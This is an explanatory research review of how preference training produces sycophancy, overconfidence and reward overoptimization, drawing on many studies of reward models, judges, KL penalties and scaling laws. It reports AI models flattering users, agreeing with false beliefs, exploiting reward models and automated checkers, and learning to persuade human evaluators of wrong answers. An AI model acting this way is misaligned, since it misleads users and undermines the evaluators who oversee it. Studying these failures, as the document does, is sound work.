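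Experiments with Claude 2's reward model had mixed results. Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. Choosing from more answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, giving the answer a user suggests and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the chosen answers were still more sycophantic than those the same reward model chose when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to praise a text more when the user said they liked it.

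A further test used answers from a model told to agree with the misconceptions. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which chose a truthful answer whenever there was one, did so about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. Choosing with the reward model still led to less sycophancy than taking an answer at random.

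#### Sycophancy from other sources

Preference training can't be the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute. They add that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, but it persisted. Yang and colleagues found on their benchmarks that most sycophancy was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and they attribute more of it to the earlier stages than Sharma and colleagues do.

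Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants trained on human feedback, and all five were sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for instance, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. These results show how common sycophancy was, but they can't show what caused it without a comparison to versions of the same assistants that had no preference training.

The prompt can also affect inappropriate agreement, meaning a failure to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the answers of 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points when the profile was included, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models were not trained between the two conditions, although earlier training may have made some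 of them more sensitive to the profile.

#### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback in the update. This is the best-known case of the problem in a deployed product, and it fits the idea that optimising for approval produces flattery. But the update wasn't a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from any one training signal.

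Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from comparisons because a user rates a single answer. There is no mixed pair, so Theorems 4 and 5 don't apply directly. The covariance rule still does, because it holds for any score. If flattering answers get more approval, a policy trained to maximise approval will flatter more. The person giving the rating has usually written the prompt too, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias in that situation.

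A single rating records whether the user found the answer good enough, which a comparison doesn't. But flattery can raise a rating just as it can win a comparison, so replacing pairs with separate ratings wouldn't remove the incentive to flatter.

### Reward models and judges that oppose flattery

Some newer reward models appear to penalise flattery. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) introduces a software library for examining reward models and tries it on two open ones, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Both scored the sycophantic answer much lower in each test pair. There were only two pairs, though, and Nadaf warns that the effect sizes are unstable with so few.

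Another test in the same work seems to give the opposite result, though neither test is strong evidence about how Skywork would affect a policy. Nadaf found a direction in Skywork's internal activations that separates agreeing text from other text. Adding this direction raised the score by about one point per unit. Adding the directions for confidence and for hedging also raised the score, even though those two should be near opposites. All six directions he tried had this effect, so they may share something unrelated to the traits they were named after.

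Developers might also try to avoid human bias by having a language model label the answers under written principles. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't always work. The researchers turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, into a list of 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open models each ranked candidate answers under the constitution and scored them on the criteria. The researchers then fitted a reward as a weighted sum of those scores, choosing the weights that best predicted each model's rankings.

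For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so a more sycophantic answer received a higher reward when its other scores stayed the same. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma's positive weight may partly reflect something that tends to accompany sycophancy, such as warmth, because the regression included many overlapping criteria.

A judge's instructions can also introduce the bias by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony favoured answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on rewards from judges that followed 20 such sets of rules. They compared each resulting model with one trained under rules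 for the opposite value.

After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the original rules and 36.9% under the opposite ones. The gap was only 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and grew throughout training. All 20 comparisons went in the same direction, but the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Twenty values picked at random produced effects in both directions. The experiment shows that an automated judge can create an incentive for sycophancy and that optimisation strengthens it, but not how often this happens in practice.

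### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward directly, by subtracting a penalty λ from every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Their aim is to stop training from increasing agreement while changing the rest of the policy as little as possible. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy does, Theorem 6 identifies the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF solution. With m1 and m0 as the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers, the penalty is

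λ = β·log(m1/m0),

or zero if this is negative. If every agreeing answer scores exactly one point higher than every correcting one, the penalty is one point for any β. In general, though, it depends on the pressure. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with the same average, but the SD is 1.2 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones. The right penalty is then 0.22 at β = 1 and 2.2 at β = 0.1, because stronger optimisation draws more heavily on the highest scores. A penalty chosen for light training could be far too small for heavy training.

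The correction also keeps agreement at the base policy's level instead of eliminating it. If the base policy agrees with half of its users' false beliefs, the corrected policy will too. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version prevents agreement from increasing on average.

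Either version needs a detector for both the false belief and the agreement, because penalising all agreement would also punish a model for confirming true beliefs. Fein and colleagues had this problem when they tried to remove agreement from reward models. Detection is difficult because users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

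Gaebler and colleagues built a sycophancy detector that doesn't require knowing whether the user is right. It compares the model's answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance has changed. They increased the sycophancy penalty in their reward, chose the highest-scoring candidate answer for each prompt, and trained the models on those answers with SFT. To measure the result, they had the models rate the same text on a five-point scale when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it.

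The difference between the two ratings fell substantially for all three models, including on a type of text left out of training. Some difference remained, partly because the detector sometimes wrongly gave a more sycophantic answer a low score, and a strong penalty then favoured that answer. This is a small example of the exploitation that Shapira and colleagues warn about. Gaebler and colleagues selected from fixed sets of answers, so their method put limited pressure on the detector. How well the method would work under full reinforcement learning is unknown.

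### Rewards for sounding sure

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that RLHF tends to make models overstate their confidence in their answers. The paper traces this to the reward models used for PPO, which were biased towards answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality.

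Such a bias leaves a policy no reason to report its uncertainty honestly. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question and has to state a confidence c between 0 and 1. If the reward simply rises with c, the best choice is always c = 1. A reward could instead deduct (1−c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong. The expected deduction would be

0.7·(1−c)² + 0.3·c²,

which is smallest at c = 0.7. The model would then do best by being honest, but this reward requires somebody to know whether each answer is correct. A rater who can't check the answer doesn't have that information.

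*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* proposes two changes to PPO. The first includes explicit confidence scores in the reward model's training, so that the reward better reflects whether stated confidence matches the quality of the answer. The second leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts each reward score during PPO based on how far it is above or below a running average of past scores. Both reduced calibration error and performed about as well as standard PPO. This suggests that training could have produced its other gains with less overconfidence.

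A penalty for hedging, such as the one Fein and colleagues reduced, has much the same effect as a bonus for confidence, and even a small penalty could matter. If a hedge lowers the score by 0.3, a hedged answer still wins 43% of comparisons against an otherwise equal answer without one. But if 30% of the base policy's answers contain a hedge, maximising the score at β = 0.1 would reduce that to about 2%. A policy trained on demonstrations would hedge about as often as the writers did, though not necessarily on the questions it is likely to get wrong.

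Not all reward models give confident answers higher scores. In Nadaf's tests, ArmoRM scored the more confident answers higher and Skywork scored them lower, again with only two pairs. The newer Skywork model that Lamparth and colleagues used didn't raise stated confidence by itself. As with bold type and emojis, the result seems to depend on the reward model. These experiments don't show whether human raters themselves mark down hedging or whether the reward models learned to penalise it for some other reason, for example because hedged answers in the training data were more often wrong.

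### Convincing raters of wrong answers

A confident tone is especially useful to a policy when raters can't check the content. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a compressed version of what people want, so very different answers can receive the same score. A valid proof and an invented argument may look equally good to a flawed evaluator, and if the invented argument is easier to produce, optimisation will favour it.

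A hypothetical example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose that raters approve 80% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and that the model is right half the time. Overall approval is then 60%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% would raise approval to 64%. Making the wrong answers as convincing as the right ones would raise approval to 80% with no improvement in accuracy, and the model would then gain nothing by being right more often. In general, the reward for accuracy depends on how well raters can tell right answers from wrong ones, and more persuasive wrong answers make that harder.

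*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides experimental evidence of this. The researchers trained models to answer questions and to write programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark with automatic tests. Human evaluators judged the results, and the researchers could check those judgements against the correct answers and the tests. They conclude that training on an imperfect reward taught the models to exploit human weaknesses and to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. If an evaluator approves a wrong program, even a reward model that predicted her judgement perfectly would give that program a high score.

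To find out how much the reward was to blame, the researchers repeated the training with a reward for correctness alone. The question-answering model was rewarded only for correct answers, and the coding model only for programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, but human approval rose only slightly in some cases and fell in others. On the question-answering task, the new reward did not encourage good explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing. This led evaluators to mark answers as "unsure" and approve fewer of them, even though more were correct. A developer who used their approval to choose between the two kinds of training could have picked the less accurate model.

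## How the true score rises and then falls as the learned score is maximised

Gao and colleagues measured the gold reward at many levels of optimisation. Their curves are the best-known evidence that the gold reward rises and then falls as a policy maximises the proxy reward.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. A policy trained on the InstructGPT demonstrations wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model scored them. The researchers always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels had none of the noise of human choices. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept 10,000 for testing.

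They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model. PPO ran without a KL penalty except in one separate experiment. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

Best-of-N doesn't need new draws for every value of N. A researcher can draw one pool of S answers to a prompt, sort it from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and calculate how often each answer would win. The answer in position i wins a random selection of N answers with probability

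C(i−1, N−1) / C(S, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to pools of 256 answers. In a pool of four with N = 2, the top answer wins half the time, the second a third of the time and the third a sixth. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score for that N.

The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be erratic. Gao and colleagues give the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example, with a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing the answers. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of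 0.55.

### Two formulas for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe these averages if d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, measures the distance moved. The square root is a natural choice. In the earlier length example, a shift of s standard deviations cost s²/2 nats, so the gain in score was proportional to the square root of the divergence. With R as the average gold reward, the formulas are

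R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and their values differ by method and reward model. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later.

For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2 (round numbers for illustration), the peak is 1.25 at 6.25 nats, or about best-of-1,400. At best-of-60,000 the gold reward is still 1.16. It would return to zero at 25 nats, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so best-of-N becomes impractical long before then.

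Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Each update starts from the policy the previous one produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The formula puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the return to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 9*, from the published curves, that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL as best-of-N. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

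Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold reward up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small d, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

With larger reward models, gold reward peaked higher and declined more slowly, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with the number of reward model parameters. Policy size made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, although Gao and colleagues tested only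 two sizes and warn that much more capable models might deliberately manipulate a proxy.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random errors in the proxy explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but not why it falls. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among answers with proxy score x, the average gold score is

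x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise varies as much as the gold score, the ratio is one half, and an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an average gold score of 1. Selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for positive noise, an effect Gao and colleagues call by its established name, regressional Goodhart. But the ratio is always positive, so more optimisation still raises the gold score.

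The gold score falls only if the proxy has errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the proxy's relation to the gold score weakens or reverses. A few such answers can cause a fall. Suppose the gold scores of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and the proxy scores these answers perfectly. One answer in 1,000 is gibberish with a gold score of −2, but the proxy gives it 10.

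| N | Chance that gibberish wins | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | −2.0 |

A test on random pairs would barely detect the fault, because about 99.8% of them contain no gibberish. The proxy's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under strong optimisation.

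The shape of the true-reward curve depends on the errors in the learned score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-N must eventually lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises that analysis and notes that the true reward can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

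Many of the errors that a policy exploits differ from one reward model to the next, even when the training data are identical. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and also tried mislabelling a quarter of the comparisons. They trained five proxies on the same labels with different random seeds. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers, the gold reward did not decline when they used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement between the proxies. Averaging the five scores was not enough to prevent a decline when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the lowest-score and penalty methods reduced the decline but did not eliminate it on their own.

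### The same pattern with human raters and written criteria

Human judgements can produce a similar rise and fall, as in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which compares human annotators with simulated ones, win rates rose and then fell as models scored higher on the learned reward. The simulated annotators reproduced the fall only when their choices were made more variable, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent labels cause part of the overoptimisation seen with people. But Gao and colleagues got a decline from perfectly consistent labels, so inconsistency can't be the whole cause.

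The decline also occurs without pairwise comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes policies trained on rubric rewards, which score an answer against a list of written criteria. On a set of difficult health questions unlike the training prompts, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 percentage points from its peak. These results suggest that maximising an imperfect score causes the decline, whether or not that score came from pairwise preferences.

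### How the number of comparisons matters

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, whatever their size. Beyond that point, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced the later decline.

Repeating the same comparisons did not help the proxies, which needed new information. A proxy that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on test pairs, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of steps as the four passes, but gave a loss of 0.655 and a substantially higher gold reward after optimisation.

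Developers can also spread the labelling over several rounds, retraining the proxy each time on the latest policy's answers. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single stage is βd log k, assuming that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. The researchers did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. The prediction also leaves α unchanged, so fresh rounds would reduce the later decline but not the loss from random errors.

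### Decline without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model and generates no new answers during training. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven KL coefficients for each method. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones.

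As the allowed KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. When the constraint was weak, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to fall almost immediately. The largest model was more robust, and it showed little or no decline with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

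Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-N formula. The data therefore support a peak followed by a decline, but don't favour either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether length caused the rise and fall. Adding a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model improved its length-corrected win rate, but the rise and fall remained, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. When the KL budget was small, the penalised model did worse than the one trained without the penalty.

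Their other measurements suggest why. The researchers checked how well an answer's length predicted the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. Length predicted this ratio best for small models and small KL budgets, whereas the win rate fell at large budgets. Much of the change in probabilities at large budgets must therefore have involved something other than length, which a length penalty can't correct.

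The DPO loss allows this movement because it can reach its minimum when the policy mostly gives an answer that no rater has seen, as in the earlier three-answer example. Rafailov and colleagues ran small simulations with a single comparison, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

A developer could easily miss the decline, because the DPO policy's training loss and its accuracy at predicting which answer raters chose had little or no correlation with its win rate. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting for a similar reason. A developer can detect overfitting by checking the same measure on new examples, but an overoptimised policy can keep improving on that measure with new examples too.

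### How far more labels raise the peak

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They found that the highest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence that the policy may have from the base policy.

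The theory treats training as a selection problem. It models the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best score rises on average with the number of draws, but more and more slowly. The best of 10 draws averages 1.5σ above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5σ, the best of 1,000 averages 3.2σ and the best of 10,000 averages 3.9σ. For m draws, the best averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

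Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons cover at most 2M. The labels carry no information about any other answer, because the scores are independent. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of the answers that the labels cover. If only a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The KL budget imposes a separate limit of σ√(2K), for the same reason as in the length example, and the smaller limit applies. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking of the set. They prove that the same kind of growth holds with noisy labels if the policy ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win.

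A KL budget much larger than log(pM) therefore brings no further gain. The theory explains this ceiling but not a later fall. Its ideal proxy assigns each answer its expected gold score given the labels, so it is right on average however hard the policy maximises it. A trained reward model, however, can be confidently wrong about answers that the labels don't cover.

#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, giving 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They either chose answers by best-of-N or reweighted the answers by the exponential of the proxy score to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. For each proxy, they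 recorded the highest gold reward at any level of optimisation.

The table gives R², the share of the variation that a curve explains, for several curves fitted to these peaks. Each curve has two free constants. The noisy labels came from the Bradley–Terry model and differed from the noiseless ones in about a third of cases.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
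| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. √log M fits better than log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but the two curves fit about equally well for the smallest proxy.

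#### What ten times more labels buy

Suppose a developer has 30,000 comparisons and pays to increase the number to 300,000. The square root of log M rises from 3.21 to 3.55, so the gain increases by about 11% if it is exactly proportional to √log M and the KL budget is large enough. Another tenfold increase, to 3 million, would add about 9%. To double the original gain, log M would have to quadruple, which would take 30,000⁴ comparisons, or about 8 × 10¹⁷.

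The fitted curves include an added constant, so these percentages are only a guide. Comparing each step with the whole range of the experiment gives a result that doesn't depend on the constants. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons gives 33% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 under the √log M curve, or 37% under log M. If growth were proportional to M, it would give 90%.

More labels also justify slightly more optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by 2.3 nats, which in best-of-N means about ten times as many candidates. For KL-penalised training on normally distributed scores with an SD of one, the divergence is 1/(2β²), where β is the KL coefficient. Setting this equal to log M lowers the coefficient only from 0.22 for 30,000 comparisons to 0.20 for 300,000.

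#### Limits of the formula

The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest training set to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the improvement may have come from a wider range of prompts. Developers who collect one comparison per prompt could see a different curve.

The recorded gains also assume that optimisation stops at the peak. The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold reward. A developer doesn't have that reward, and will gain less by stopping too early or too late. The researchers did not train a policy or use human preferences, and leave both to future work.

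### What a gold model hides

A gold model can't show whether the raters it stands in for were right. Consider a learned score as the sum of three parts:

proxy = quality + rater bias + reward-model error.

The gold reward corresponds to the first two parts, so the gap between proxy and gold measures only reward-model error. If a policy pads its answers or flatters because raters like it, the gold reward rises along with the proxy.

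In the earlier length example, training at a KL coefficient of 0.1 doubled the average length without improving the answers. A gold model with the raters' preference for length would show a gain of 1.6 points, all of it from exploitation, and no decline at any level of optimisation.

More labels don't correct this. If quality and rater bias are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25, quality accounts for 1/1.25 of the variance in gold reward. Even a perfect copy of the gold model would then give only 0.8 points of quality for each point of gold reward. The formula of Aouad and colleagues would still describe how the gold reward grows with M, but a fifth of that growth would be rater bias.

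A gold model can score answers oddly too. On the riddle, the one used by Gao and colleagues gave the pothole answer a higher score than "A sponge". Most people would disagree, but in the experiment this counts as an improvement.

Penalising disagreement within an ensemble of reward models does not correct a bias they all share. Coste and colleagues trained their five proxies on identical labels, so all five would learn any bias in those labels. Lambert describes a design from Anthropic that avoids a synthetic gold model by splitting human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. The policy is trained to maximise one model's score, and both models score its outputs. The second model can expose errors peculiar to the first half of the data, but if the same group of raters supplied both halves, both models will have learned the raters' biases.

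Human judges don't necessarily solve the problem, because a policy can learn to mislead them. The results of Rafailov and colleagues are harder to classify because people supplied the labels and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Their win rate could fall because the policy's implicit reward is wrong, or because GPT-4 rejects summaries that the human raters would have liked. To measure rater bias, researchers need a standard independent of the raters' approval, such as tests for a program or a verified answer to a question.

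### The missing comparison with demonstrations

None of these experiments includes a policy trained only on demonstrations over the same range of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations to produce the starting policy, which supplies only the first point on each curve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* acknowledges that it lacks a baseline trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, because collecting its comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling.

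The curves therefore show that maximising a learned score can eventually lower the true score, but they don't prove that comparisons are easier to exploit than demonstrations. A fair test would use the same labelling budget for each kind of data, train from the same base policy, and measure the gold reward as each policy moves away from it. With unlimited demonstrations, the gold reward of the policy trained on them should level off at the demonstrators' average. With a limited number, it could also fall after long training, because the policy would start to memorise particular answers. A developer could detect this ordinary overfitting from the loss on held-out demonstrations.

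## Whether a KL penalty reduces exploitation

The gold reward tends to fall once a policy moves too far from its starting point. The KL penalty limits that movement, which keeps most of the policy's answers close to the ones the reward model was trained on.

The penalty works by making rare answers expensive. Suppose that a kind of answer makes up a share p of the base policy's output and that training raises the share to q. Any policy that does this has a KL divergence of at least

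q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log[(1−q)/(1−p)].

| Share under the base policy | Cost of adding 20 percentage points (nats) | Cost of making it universal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.89 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001% | 2.3 | 13.8 |

If the answers in the last row are gibberish and the reward model wrongly gives them one extra point, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes gibberish only about 2% of the time, whereas without a penalty it would always write gibberish. The penalty can therefore protect against reward-model errors on answers that the base policy almost never gives.

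### Good and bad changes can cost the same

The KL divergence depends only on each answer's probability under the base policy and under the policy being trained. Suppose the base policy agrees with mistaken users in 20% of its answers and double-checks its arithmetic in another 20%. Doubling either rate produces a divergence of 0.10 nats, so both changes receive the same penalty. They can differ only in reward, and if the reward model overrates agreement, the penalty does not correct that error.

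A bad change can even incur a smaller KL penalty than a good one. Padding and agreement are already common in most base policies, so amplifying them adds little KL divergence. Solving a hard problem every time adds 4.6 nats if the base policy solves it once in a hundred tries, whereas agreeing with every mistaken user adds 1.6 nats if the base policy already agrees with about one in five.

The penalty also can't change the balance between quality and padding when both raise the reward. In the earlier length example with a quality score added, training raises quality by 1/β points and length by 20/β words. A larger β reduces both, but the policy still adds 20 words for every point of quality. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that optimising over a smaller set of policies still maximises an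 imperfect proxy, and recommends correcting the reward instead.

A KL penalty also discourages a policy from correcting the base policy's faults. Removing a fault that affects 20% of answers adds 0.22 nats of KL divergence. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives an example from training with automatically checked answers, where a policy can exploit the checker instead of solving the problem. In one setting, training had made such exploits rarer than in the base model, but raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed that improvement completely and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

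### What happens when researchers vary the penalty

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in a separate experiment with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. They varied the KL coefficient and found that the penalty made the gold reward level off earlier in training but didn't change it at any given KL divergence. They compare the effect to early stopping. A developer who stops an unpenalised run at 10 nats should end up with about the same gold reward as one whose penalty holds the policy there.

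The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The extra proxy reward therefore came from reward-model error, and the gap between the two scores widened. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments for this reason.

They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. PPO also has a built-in limit on how far each update can move the policy from a recent version, which slows its drift from the starting policy. In their runs, this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

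Human ratings of InstructGPT are more favourable to the penalty. OpenAI's researchers trained versions with different KL coefficients and had people rate the answers. Ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. This is compatible with the early-stopping account. Each policy trained for a fixed number of episodes, so one without a penalty could train past its peak, while a coefficient of 2 would barely let it change. A well-chosen penalty can therefore improve the final model without raising the best gold reward a run could have reached. The ratings also reflect any bias of the raters.

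The same researchers tried to use the penalty to reduce another side effect, a drop in scores on reading-comprehension tests such as DROP and SQuAD. They raised the coefficient to 2, a hundred times the usual value, and penalized divergence from the original pretrained model. The test scores still didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped significantly.

Tests from 2026 mostly support Gao and colleagues' findings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B to maximise scores from a judge built on Qwen3-14B, with the larger gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The researchers compared KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed that the policies exploited the training judge to a similar degree at every weight. A much larger weight would eventually have stopped the policy from changing at all.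 Weights are also hard to compare between experiments, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL weight.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested KL penalties on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy learning to summarise Reddit posts. A larger penalty coefficient kept the policy at lower KL divergences, but the policy also explored less. SignCert-PO, which suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward than any of the coefficients tried. The researchers explain that the KL penalty controls how far the policy moves, whereas their method controls the direction. The comparison comes from the method's own developers and uses a very small model.

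One result suggests that the path a policy takes during training matters, as well as its final distance from π0. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines reference resets, which periodically replace π0 in the penalty with the latest policy. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after i rounds is proportional to π0·exp(i·r/β). A single run with coefficient β/i has the same optimum. The paper therefore also tests lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i while keeping the original π0, which worked better than a fixed coefficient but not as well as resets. The paper suggests that resets keep the policy near answers on which the reward model proved reliable in the previous round.

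Some developers now omit the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* cites two 2025 projects that trained models to reason without it, one of them using rule-based rewards. A rule that checks a final answer is usually harder to exploit than a learned score, so these successes are weak evidence about whether training on preferences needs the penalty.

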